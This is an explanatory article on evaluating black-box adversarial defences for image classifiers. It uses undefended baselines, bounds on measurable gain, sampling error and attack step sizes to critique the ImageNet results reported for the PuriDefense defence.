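# Checking attack strength on undefended models in black-box defence papers

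## Robust accuracy and the purpose of an undefended baseline

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Neural networks trained to do this do well on ordinary photographs but badly on adversarial images, which are photographs that an algorithm has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) writes the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ the change, and requires that f(x′) ≠ f(x) for the classifier f. Defence papers normally compare f(x′) with the true label y instead, so an attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ y.

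Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial images. Some retrain the network on these images, some add random noise to each input, and some apply a filter meant to remove the adversarial change. To show that a defence works, researchers usually attack the classifier with and without it and report the share of test images that each version still labels correctly. The version without the defence is the undefended model, a normally trained copy of the same classifier, and its row in the results table is the undefended baseline. Readers tend to treat that row as the figure to beat, but it can also serve as a check on the attack.

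Most such tables use either CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny images in ten classes, or ImageNet, a public collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes. ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network, is a common ImageNet classifier. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly, is about 76%.

### How large a change counts

Without a limit on δ, an attacker could replace the cat image with one of a fire engine, so every test has to measure the size of δ and limit it. Most tests use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The limit is the success threshold, ε, and a wrong label counts as a success only if the size of the change is within it.

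*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. An image file stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. On the rescaled range, 4/255 is about 0.0157. On the original range, it allows each number to change by up to 4 in either direction, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 116 to 124. An attack may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture at once.

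If every value moves by the full 4/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.0157 × √150,528, or about 6.1. Unlike an ℓ∞ limit, an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change some values more by changing others less. With ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm, the attacker can shift every value by about two steps out of 255, or change only nine values, each from 0 to 255. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a threshold without its norm. Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work, which used values chosen so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the limit.

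### White-box and black-box attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and all its parameters, and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value increases the network's error. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). As *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes it, PGD starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image. It then takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, moves the result back within the limit if necessary, and repeats this process, perhaps a thousand times.

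A black-box attacker can only submit images to the network and see its answers. A query is one image submitted and one answer received, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make for each image under attack. The attacker cannot see the network's gradient, so it has to work out from the answers which directions to change the image in.

The difficulty of a black-box attack depends on what the model returns for each query, and *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks on this basis. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the network's confidence in each class. The attacker can then track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The label changes once the margin falls below zero. If a trial change lowers the margin from 0.70 to 0.69, the label stays the same, but the attacker learns that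 the change helped. NES, a score-based attack, estimates a gradient from the scores of many randomly perturbed copies of the image. Square Attack, also score-based, searches at random by altering square patches.

A decision-based attack, such as Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump, receives only the label. The same trial change now returns "tabby cat" both times, and the attacker learns nothing from it, because the label changes only at the boundary between two classes. Decision-based attacks are therefore much slower and need many more queries, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences.

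### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Take n test images x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ. The number that everyone would like to have is the accuracy under the best possible attack:

R*(f) = the share of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The difficulty lies in "every". Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is in general intractable, and NP-hard (no known method stays practical as the problem grows) even for a network with a single layer. So researchers run some attack A, which offers one candidate A(xᵢ) within the limit for each image, and they count what survives:

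R_A(f) = the share of images i for which f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ.

Croce and colleagues use "robust accuracy" to mean R*, but the figure that papers report under that name is R_A, and the two can differ widely. R_A is an upper bound on R*, because an image that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change is also classified correctly under the one the attack tried. R_A can be higher than R* because a correct label shows only that the attack's candidate was not adversarial. The attack may have missed an adversarial image by stopping a few steps short or starting in a poor direction. How close R_A is to R* therefore depends on the attack. Croce and colleagues mention the step size and the number of iterations as two settings that can make a model look more robust than it is.

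Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify within the attack's limits. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, so a model with 76% clean accuracy and a 25% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 57%. The measured success rate is only a lower bound on what a better attack would achieve, just as measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

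In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap the model's obscurity to an attack. They define it as L − L̂, where L is the model's average loss under the worst permitted change and L̂ is its average loss under the attack actually run. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, obscurity equals R_A − R*, the percentage points of measured accuracy that are due to the attack's failures. A high score may therefore mean that the model has few adversarial images near the test images, or that it has many that this attack cannot find. The paper argues that without a model that some efficient attack can search thoroughly, it is hard to tell whether "high evaluation scores reflect strong defenses or weak attacks".

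Among the defences Uesato and colleagues rebuilt was a denoising network that had won a public competition in 2017. With the denoiser in place, the classifier labelled 75% of ImageNet images correctly at ε = 2/255 when the adversarial images were made by attacking the classifier alone. Accuracy fell to 0% when they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy with PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture, fell from 75% to about 10% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With JPEG compression, accuracy on transferred ImageNet images was 15%, compared with 0% for the undefended model. It also fell to 0% when the attack included the compression step.

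One method, adversarial training, held up. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under the gradient-free attack that had defeated PixelDefend. Because strong attacks do not reduce every model's accuracy to near zero, their results can distinguish a real defence from one that only makes adversarial examples harder to find.

### The undefended model as a control

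Obscurity can't be calculated directly because it depends on R*, which is unknown, but researchers already have a good idea of R* for ordinary classifiers with no defence. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 76.13% clean accuracy to 0.13% under twenty steps of PGD at ε = 3.0, which must be an ℓ2 distance for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. VGG16, an older network, fell from 73.36% to 0.35%, while a ResNet-50 trained for robustness kept 35.16% accuracy under the same attack. On the RobustBench project page, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a normally trained CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

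A black-box attacker lacks the gradient that these attackers had, which makes adversarial images harder to find but does not remove them. Whether a permitted change can fool the network depends on the network and the threshold, not on the attacker's access. So if a table reports 60% robust accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 at a threshold where strong attacks leave it near zero, almost all of that 60% consists of images with an adversarial version that the attack missed, and the figure mainly reflects the attack's weakness. Laboratories use positive controls in the same way. They run a test on a sample known to contain the substance, and count a negative result against the test.

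The comparison needs similar thresholds, because robust accuracy approaches clean accuracy for any model and any attack as ε shrinks towards zero. A high score at a very small ε may therefore be genuine.

In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, which had 75% clean accuracy, on 100 ImageNet images at ε = 2/255. They used three gradient-free methods: NES, a close relative called SPSA, and ZOO, which adjusts pixel values coordinate by coordinate. Each attack ran for up to 300 iterations. They varied only the number of trial measurements the attack averaged before each step.

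| Measurements per step | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under NES | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The classifier and the threshold are the same in every cell, yet robust accuracy ranges from 72% to 0%. With only 100 images, the smaller differences are noise, but the trend down each column is real. Someone who saw only the top right cell would think that an ordinary ResNet-50 was almost immune to attack. Uesato and colleagues ran ZOO without the shortcuts its inventors had used on ImageNet, so the column doesn't show ZOO at its best. The attacks that reached 0% were allowed up to 300 steps of 8,192 measurements, or about 2.5 million measurements per image, compared with 76,800 in the top row, although most of the attacks succeeded well before the maximum.

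Carlini and colleagues include this kind of control in their checklist: "Attack a similar-but-undefended model and verify attacks succeed." A defence usually involves several changes to a base model, some for security and others to repair the side effects of the security measures. They advise removing all the security components, keeping the other changes, and attacking the resulting model. If it still appears robust, "it is likely the attack is being artificially broken by those non-defense components". For a defence with an adjustable constant, they also recommend setting the constant where it should give no protection and showing that the model becomes vulnerable.

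A plain ResNet-50 has no leftover components, so the diagnosis does not apply exactly. If an attack fails on it, the more likely causes are the attack's code and settings. Carlini and colleagues remark elsewhere in the guide that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how people apply them. They were also writing about white-box evaluations, whereas a black-box attack can fail because its query budget is too small, even when it is well tuned.

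When the defended and undefended models have nearly equal accuracy under attack, the conclusion depends on how high that accuracy is. Suppose both models classify 1% of the images correctly under attack. Each figure is an upper bound, so each model's accuracy under the best possible attack lies between 0 and 1%, and the result shows that the defence adds at most one percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues reached similar findings with adaptive attacks, which are redesigned using knowledge of the defence. They broke thirteen published defences, reducing most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model.

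Now suppose the undefended model keeps 70% and the defended one 71%. This time the bounds don't show whether the defence helps, because the attack was too weak. Under the best attack, the defended model's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 71%, and the undefended model's is probably close to zero if strong attacks at that threshold have broken similar models before. The defence could therefore be useless or excellent. Running the same attack on more test images wouldn't settle this, since it would only measure the same two accuracies more precisely.

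A defender might reply that the weak attacker is the one who matters, since a company can cap the number of queries it answers. The 70% may then be a fair estimate of what this algorithm achieves under the cap, but the algorithm would pose little threat to an undefended model, so the defence has little to prevent. The estimate also covers only one algorithm, and others can give very different results. In the ImageNet table of Guo and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-50 looks robust to NES, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, but its accuracy collapses under Square Attack.

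## How a weak attack limits what a comparison can show

PuriDefense, which Guo and colleagues propose, cuts each submitted image into patches and passes each patch through a small network trained to remove adversarial changes. It picks these networks at random from a pool and picks again for every query, so an attacker who compares the model's outputs for two nearly identical images cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the images and how much from the networks.

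Guo and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in the body of their paper and on ImageNet in an appendix. For ImageNet, they drew 2,000 validation images from 200 randomly chosen classes and ran five attacks on a ResNet-50, with and without various defences. The perturbation limit was ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for NES, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, and 5.0 in the ℓ2 norm for Boundary Attack and SimBA. SimBA is a score-based attack that tries one small random change at a time and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. They recorded accuracy after 200 and 2,500 queries per image, which they call mild and extreme attacks.

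Of the other defences in the table, spatial smoothing is a fixed filter that blends neighbouring pixels, and DISCO is an earlier purifier, which Guo and colleagues ran without randomness. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding Gaussian noise to every query. For adversarial training, Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), both alone and with PuriDefense in front of it. The results after 2,500 queries, in per cent, were as follows.

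| Model | Clean | NES | SimBA | Square | Boundary | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.5 | 61.2 | 50.8 | 5.2 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Adversarial training | 57.5 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 68.2 | 59.4 | 28.2 | 2.3 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Random noise | 64.7 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| DISCO | 67.7 | 60.9 | 25.7 | 5.1 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| PuriDefense | 66.7 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
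| PuriDefense with adversarial training | 57.8 | 54.7 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 56.1 |

Under HopSkipJump, PuriDefense and no defence both score 66.0%, and under NES and Boundary Attack they are less than two points apart. Only Square Attack seriously damages the undefended network, with SimBA falling between it and the other three. NES is weak here because it ran with a very small step size, and Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are weak because they normally need far more than 2,500 queries. In all three cases, the attack does so little damage to the undefended network that the comparison shows little about whether PuriDefense helps.

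### The largest measurable gain

Write f for the undefended model and g for the defended one. C is clean accuracy and R_A is accuracy under attack A. An image that g mislabels before the attack counts as an error afterwards too, so R_A(g) cannot be higher than C(g). Subtracting the undefended model's score from both sides gives

R_A(g) − R_A(f) ≤ C(g) − R_A(f).

The right-hand side is the largest measurable gain, the improvement a researcher would record if attack A failed on every image that the defended model classified correctly. A researcher can calculate it without attacking the defended model, because it depends only on that model's clean accuracy and the undefended baseline. For PuriDefense under HopSkipJump, it is 66.7 − 66.0, or 0.7 percentage points.

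The same quantity can be split into two parts:

C(g) − R_A(f) = [C(f) − R_A(f)] − [C(f) − C(g)].

The first bracket is the accuracy the undefended model loses to the attack, and the second is the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence. HopSkipJump lowers the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy by 10.5 points. PuriDefense lowers clean accuracy by 9.8 points, so the largest gain it could show is 0.7 points. A defence can therefore show a benefit only if the attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy by more than the defence lowers clean accuracy. The next table compares the largest measurable gain with the observed gain for two of the defences, in percentage points.

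| Attack | Lost by undefended model | PuriDefense, largest gain | PuriDefense, observed gain | Adversarial training, largest gain | Adversarial training, observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.3 | 5.5 | 1.7 | −3.7 | −10.1 |
| SimBA | 25.7 | 15.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| Square | 71.3 | 61.5 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 41.6 |
| Boundary | 11.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −7.4 | −7.9 |
| HopSkipJump | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −8.5 | −8.7 |

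Adversarial training does worst here because it lowers clean accuracy by 19 points, more than NES, Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump lowers the undefended model's accuracy. Its largest measurable gain is therefore negative for all three attacks. Even if the adversarially trained network had withstood every attempt on every image, it would have scored 57.5% in those columns and still ranked below the undefended model.

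With 200 queries, PuriDefense has even less room to show an improvement. The undefended model keeps 72.9% accuracy under NES, 70.7% under Boundary Attack and 68.3% under HopSkipJump, all higher than PuriDefense's clean accuracy. Even if PuriDefense had lost no accuracy to these attacks, it would have scored 6.2, 4.0 and 1.6 points lower than the undefended model. Under SimBA it could have gained at most 1.2 points. Square Attack cut the undefended model to 37.6%, so PuriDefense could have gained up to 29.1 points.

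### Whether the scores come from the same images

The inequality holds only if clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are measured on the same images. Otherwise, one set might be easier than the other. The PuriDefense paper reports some odd numbers on this point.

Guo and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set. The undefended ResNet-50 scored 75.9%, close to the 76.5% in the table, but the defended models all did much better than they had on the 2,000 images. PuriDefense reached about 74% (66.7% in the table), random noise 70.2% (64.7%) and the adversarially trained model 64.0% (57.5%). If the 2,000 images were unusually hard, the undefended model should have scored lower on them too. The table's 76.5% also matches the published figure for that network, so Guo and colleagues may have copied it instead of measuring it on their sample. The model's actual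 accuracy on the sample is probably close to 76.5%, since it was still 72.9% accurate after 200 queries of NES.

An error in the undefended model's clean accuracy would change only the "lost by undefended model" column in the second table, because that accuracy cancels out of the largest measurable gain. An error in PuriDefense's clean accuracy would matter more. If the true figure on the attacked images were 74%, PuriDefense could have gained 8 points under HopSkipJump. Such an error seems unlikely, though, because the defended models scored almost exactly their listed clean accuracy where an attack had barely begun: 66.6% for PuriDefense after 200 queries of Boundary Attack, and 57.5% for the adversarially trained model after 200 queries of HopSkipJump. This match would be expected if each model's clean and attacked accuracies were measured on the same images.

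The discrepancy also affects how much clean accuracy the defence appears to lose. Guo and colleagues describe PuriDefense's clean accuracy as comparable to that of a standard model, which is fair if the figures are 74% against 75.9% but generous if they are 66.7% against 76.5%.

In five places in the full ImageNet results, a model scored higher under attack than on clean images. Four of these are for random noise under the two decision-based attacks, where the model scored up to 65.5% against a clean accuracy of 64.7%. The noise is different on every query, so an image close to the boundary between two classes may get a wrong label the first time and the right one the next. Two measurements of the model without any attack could differ by this much. For random defences, clean accuracy is therefore only an approximate upper limit on accuracy under attack. The scores also suggest that the attacks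 had almost no effect on this model.

The fifth case is harder to explain. Spatial smoothing has a clean accuracy of 68.2% but scored 71.5% after 200 queries of NES, a difference of 66 images out of 2,000. Randomness in the defence can't explain this, because a fixed filter gives the same result for the same image every time. The most likely explanation seems to be a difference in the images, the preprocessing or the counting. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely much on gaps of two or three points anywhere in the NES column.

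### A check against known robustness

Other researchers have measured the robustness of two of the seven models with much stronger attacks. Guo and colleagues took these two, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, from the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automatic attacks, some of which have access to the gradient. At the same threshold of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, Croce and colleagues list the ordinary network at 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained network, from Salman and colleagues, at 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust.

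The adversarially trained model should therefore score about 35 points higher than the other model. It scores 41.6 points higher under Square Attack, but 10.1 points lower under NES and 8.7 points lower under HopSkipJump, even though the models and the threshold are the same as on the leaderboard. The NES and HopSkipJump results put the models in the wrong order, by margins too large to attribute to chance.

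Boundary Attack and SimBA need a separate check because their limit of 5.0 is in the ℓ2 norm. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, PGD left a standard ResNet-50 with almost no accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 3.0. Every adversarial image within 3.0 is also within 5.0, so accuracy should be almost zero at 5.0 too. In the PuriDefense table, the standard ResNet-50 has 64.9% accuracy under Boundary Attack and 50.8% under SimBA.

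Even Square Attack misses many adversarial examples. It reduces the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 46.8%, well above the leaderboard's 34.96% under AutoAttack, even though the model had a lower clean accuracy in Guo and colleagues' sample. The model kept 81% of its clean accuracy under Square Attack and 55% under AutoAttack.

The leaderboard has no figure for PuriDefense or for random noise because Croce and colleagues accept only models that give the same answer to the same image every time. They exclude other defences because these often just make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The undefended model's accuracy under the best attack is about zero, and Square Attack shows that PuriDefense's is at most 59.1%. The true gain from PuriDefense in the ℓ∞ norm is therefore between 0 and 59 points, and the tie under HopSkipJump does not narrow that range.

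### Sampling error

A score from 2,000 images is also an estimate of the score on all such images. If a model classifies a share p of n images correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 2,000, this is 1.07 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 2.1 points either way. If two models scoring near 65% were tested on separate samples of this size, the difference between their scores would have a margin of about 3 points.

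PuriDefense leads the undefended model by 1.7 points under NES and 0.4 under Boundary Attack, and ties with it under HopSkipJump, so all three differences are within that margin. Guo and colleagues highlight the best defence in each column at 2,500 queries. In the NES column, this is random noise, which beats PuriDefense by 63.0% to 62.9%, a difference of two images.

The 3-point margin is too wide if both models were tested on the same images, as they presumably were here. Only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong help show which model is better. Suppose that, of n images, PuriDefense alone gets b right under attack and the undefended model alone gets c right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and when it is small its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n.

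Under NES, PuriDefense is ahead by 34 images, or 1.7 points. If the two models disagree on only 100 images, and PuriDefense wins 67 to 33, the margin of error is about 1 point either way and the lead is probably real. If they disagree on 400, split 217 to 183, the lead is the same, but the margin of error is 2 points and the lead could easily be chance. A table of percentages doesn't include the counts b and c, so readers can't tell which case applies. They could if researchers published the result for each image.

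Even if a paired test confirmed the 1.7 points, it would show only that PuriDefense does slightly better than no defence against this run of NES. The adversarially trained model's 8.7-point deficit under HopSkipJump is in the wrong direction, even though it is several times its sampling error.

### Averages, counts and success rates

The obvious way to summarise results for seven models and five attacks is to average each model's scores across the attacks. The undefended ResNet-50 then scores 49.6% and the adversarially trained one 52.6%, a gap of 3 points, compared with about 35 on RobustBench. DISCO averages 43.9% and spatial smoothing 42.9%.

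The average is misleading because a weak attack leaves each model close to its clean accuracy. Each additional weak attack moves the average closer to clean accuracy, until the ranking mostly reflects how well the models do on ordinary photographs. Here, the undefended model scores higher than the adversarially trained one under four of the five attacks (by only 0.1 points under SimBA), so the average favours the adversarially trained model only if its lead under Square Attack exceeds the other four gaps combined.

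Counting successes gives a worse result. If a network resists an attack when it keeps at least 50% accuracy, the undefended network resists four of the five attacks. The adversarially trained network also resists four, failing only against Square Attack, where its accuracy is 46.8%. Compared attack by attack, adversarial training does better than the undefended baseline once and worse four times.

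An attacker needs only one method that works, so the lowest score in each row is a better summary. It is 5.2% for the undefended model, 46.8% for adversarial training, 2.3% for smoothing and 5.1% for DISCO. The lowest for PuriDefense is 59.1%, and for random noise it is 58.3%, under SimBA. These scores are only rough guides because the five attacks don't all use the same norm. Ideally, an image would also count as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack within the same threshold, which again requires results for individual images.

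Attack success rates seem to give a fairer comparison, because they count only the images that each model classified correctly and so don't penalise a defence for its clean accuracy. HopSkipJump succeeds on 13.7% of these images for the undefended model, 1.0% for PuriDefense and 0.3% for adversarial training. These rates correctly rank the adversarially trained model above the undefended one. A defender could reasonably argue that they also show PuriDefense stopping nearly everything HopSkipJump could do.

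A weak attack also makes the other defences look better than they are. HopSkipJump's success rate falls from 13.7% on the undefended model to 5.6% with spatial smoothing and 4.6% with DISCO, which looks like a large improvement. But Square Attack succeeds on 96.6% and 92.5% of correctly classified images for these two defences, compared with 93.2% for the undefended model, so neither offers any real protection against it. Part of the apparent improvement under HopSkipJump may come from which images are left to attack. A filter that slightly degrades every image tends to cause errors on the fragile ones, which a weak attack would have broken most easily. Those images no longer count as attack successes, because the model misclassifies them even without an attack.

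### What the Square Attack column shows

The ImageNet experiment is still useful because one of its five attacks, Square Attack, was strong enough to test the defences. Under this attack, accuracy is 5.2% for the undefended model and 59.1% with PuriDefense. The 53.9-point difference has a sampling margin of about 2.4 points, even without pairing the images.

This column also supports one of the paper's main claims, that a fixed purifier doesn't help and may do harm. DISCO scores within 0.1 points of the undefended model. Spatial smoothing scores 2.9 points lower, and that difference is probably real because sampling error is smaller for scores close to zero. The SimBA results support the claim more strongly, since both defences score more than 20 points below the undefended model. A weak attack can show that a defence is bad, because a low score is a valid upper bound on robustness whichever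 attack produced it. The HopSkipJump results show less, since DISCO and PuriDefense are 1.4 points apart.

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem about why randomness should help against attacks that estimate a gradient, such as NES. Let ν be a limit on how far the outputs of any two purifiers differ for the same image. The theorem gives an upper bound on the average squared gradient that remains after Q queries, and the bound grows with ν. They conclude that a more varied pool of purifiers makes the attack slower. But a larger upper bound only gives the attacker a weaker guarantee of success. It doesn't prove that the attack takes longer, so the claim depends on experiments. In the main one, they used Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and found that it succeeded less often as they added purifiers. The comparison is sound in one important respect, because the attack could break the undefended model.

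It is harder to tell whether PuriDefense improves on plain noise. Guo and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, call random noise "ineffective against strong attack methods", but in their ImageNet table it has the best score under the strongest attack, 60.1% to PuriDefense's 59.1%. That gap is well within sampling error, so it is sensible to treat the two as tied. PuriDefense does keep more accuracy on clean images, by 2 points in the table and about 4 on the full validation set.

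The comparison is better on CIFAR-10, where all three score-based attacks work. Each cuts the accuracy of the undefended network, a WideResNet, from 94.8% to 11.9% or less. PuriDefense beats random noise under all three, with 67.8% accuracy against 60.5% under Square Attack. But its clean accuracy is also higher by almost the same amount, at 84.1% against 77.1%, and both defences keep about four fifths of their clean accuracy under that attack. On this evidence, PuriDefense is a less damaging way to add randomness than Gaussian noise, but it doesn't seem to make the remaining correct answers much harder to attack.

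That comparison used a single noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.041. Qin and colleagues find in their analysis that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the changes the attacker makes to probe the model. More noise should therefore give more protection but reduce clean accuracy. An attacker can also lower the ratio by making larger changes, so a result against one setting of Square Attack may not hold for another.

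Another reason to treat 59.1% and 60.1% as upper bounds comes from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which warns that testing a random defence once per image understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image again. *DiffHammer* studies purifiers built on diffusion models, which are much larger than those in PuriDefense, but the arithmetic applies to both. If a defended model labels an adversarial image correctly 80% of the time, independently on each try, a single test will usually record a success for the defence, but the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

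Guo and colleagues also tried Boundary Attack on a commercial system, Google's Vision API, using one photograph of a dog. They counted the attack as successful once "dog" dropped out of the five highest-scoring labels. With 2,500 queries and no defence, they obtained an adversarial image that looked almost identical to the original. With PuriDefense in front of the service, they found no such image. Here the attack broke the undefended system, which it mostly failed to do on the ResNet-50. But the test used only one picture, and the paper describes how different the images look without giving a numerical threshold for success.

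## NES and its step size on ImageNet

In the PuriDefense experiments, NES cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 94.8% to 11.9% in 2,500 queries. With the same number of queries, it cut an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 only from 76.5% to 61.2%. ImageNet pictures are much larger, which makes the attack harder, but Guo and colleagues also used a step size twenty times smaller than on CIFAR-10. With that step size, NES probably couldn't have used the full permitted change.

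### How the attack works

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient, for black-box attacks. The attacker estimates the gradient from the model's scores, then uses the estimate in projected gradient descent in place of the true gradient.

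The attacker needs a loss, a single number to increase or decrease. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the loss can be the margin m(x), which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, Ilyas and colleagues raise the probability of that label.

To find out which changes lower the margin, the attacker draws a random pattern u, called a probe here, with one Gaussian value (mean 0, variance 1) for every value in the image. The attacker multiplies it by a small number σ and submits two images, x + σu and x − σu. Ilyas and colleagues use σ = 0.001, so a typical value changes by about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 scale. Suppose the margin is 0.698 for the first image and 0.702 for the second. The slope along u is then (0.698 − 0.702)/0.002 = −2, so moving in the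 direction of u lowers the margin. The attacker multiplies each probe by its slope and averages over n probes:

ĝ = (1/2nσ) × the sum over i of [m(x + σuᵢ) − m(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The opposite pairs remove a large source of noise. A single score of 0.698 consists almost entirely of the margin at x, 0.700, which carries no information about the slope. This margin would swamp the useful part of the score once multiplied by a random probe and divided by a tiny σ, but it cancels when the two scores in a pair are subtracted.

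The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Set the current image x to the original image.
2. Draw n probes, submit both images for each, and calculate ĝ.
3. Keep only the sign of each value in ĝ, and move every value of x by the step size η in the opposite direction, giving x − η·sign(ĝ).
4. Project the result back into the ε-ball, the set of images within ε of the original: if a value has moved further than ε, set it to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
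5. Stop if the label is wrong or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each step uses only the signs of the estimated gradient, so every value moves by exactly η, however steep the margin is. After T steps, no value can be more than Tη from where it started. An attacker limited to Q queries who uses q for each estimate can take at most Q/q steps.

### How the estimate depends on the number of probes

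Let g be the true gradient and aᵢ the component of probe uᵢ along g. For a small step size σ, the slope measured along uᵢ is aᵢ‖g‖, so the NES estimate ĝ is the average of aᵢ‖g‖uᵢ. The component of ĝ along g is ‖g‖ times the mean of aᵢ², which is about ‖g‖ because aᵢ has variance 1.

In each of the other d − 1 directions, the contributions have random signs and tend to cancel, but after n probes a typical error of ‖g‖/√n remains. The errors in all these directions combine to a length of about ‖g‖√(d/n). The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is therefore

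cos ≈ 1/√(1 + d/n) ≈ √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d.

The cosine between the estimate and the gradient is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With 100 probes, the cosine is about 0.18 on CIFAR-10, where images have d = 3,072 values, and 0.026 on ImageNet, where d = 150,528. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values, which makes the cosine seven times smaller. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 on ImageNet would take about 50,000 probes per step.

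Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove a similar result for an attacker who sees only labels. With probes at right angles to each other, the expected cosine at the boundary between two classes is c√(n/d), where c lies between 2/π and 1. For 100 probes on an ImageNet picture, they estimate it at about 0.02.

Better code wouldn't remove this limit. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) show that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, which they prove is, in a natural sense, the best estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. To improve on it, they estimate one value for each six-by-six block of pixels, since neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) addresses the same difficulty, that random probes "poorly align" with the gradient, by adding directions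 taken from other networks.

An attacker can still make progress with a cosine of 0.026, because a step needs only slightly more right signs than wrong ones. If all the values in the true gradient were the same size, an estimate from 100 probes would have the right sign for about 51% of them on ImageNet and 57% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 51 of every 100 pixel values would move the right way and 49 the wrong way, so the step would make about 2% of the progress of a step with every sign right. On CIFAR-10, it would make about 14%. The attack does slightly better on real gradients, because some of their values are much larger than others and the signs of large values are easier to estimate.

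Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how many gradient signs an attacker must get right. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly and chose the rest at random, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. One step with ε = 0.05 then made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

### The step size in the PuriDefense experiment

For ImageNet, Guo and colleagues report a step size of 0.0005 and 100 points for each gradient estimate. If each point takes one query, 2,500 queries allow at most 25 steps. A pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step would therefore change by at most 25 × 0.0005 = 0.0125, about 80% of the permitted 4/255 (0.0157).

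Strong attacks usually need the full range of permitted changes to pixel values. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD until it converged on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that most pixel values had changed by +ε or −ε, the limits of that range. With the ImageNet settings in the PuriDefense paper, NES cannot move any pixel value from its original level to either limit.

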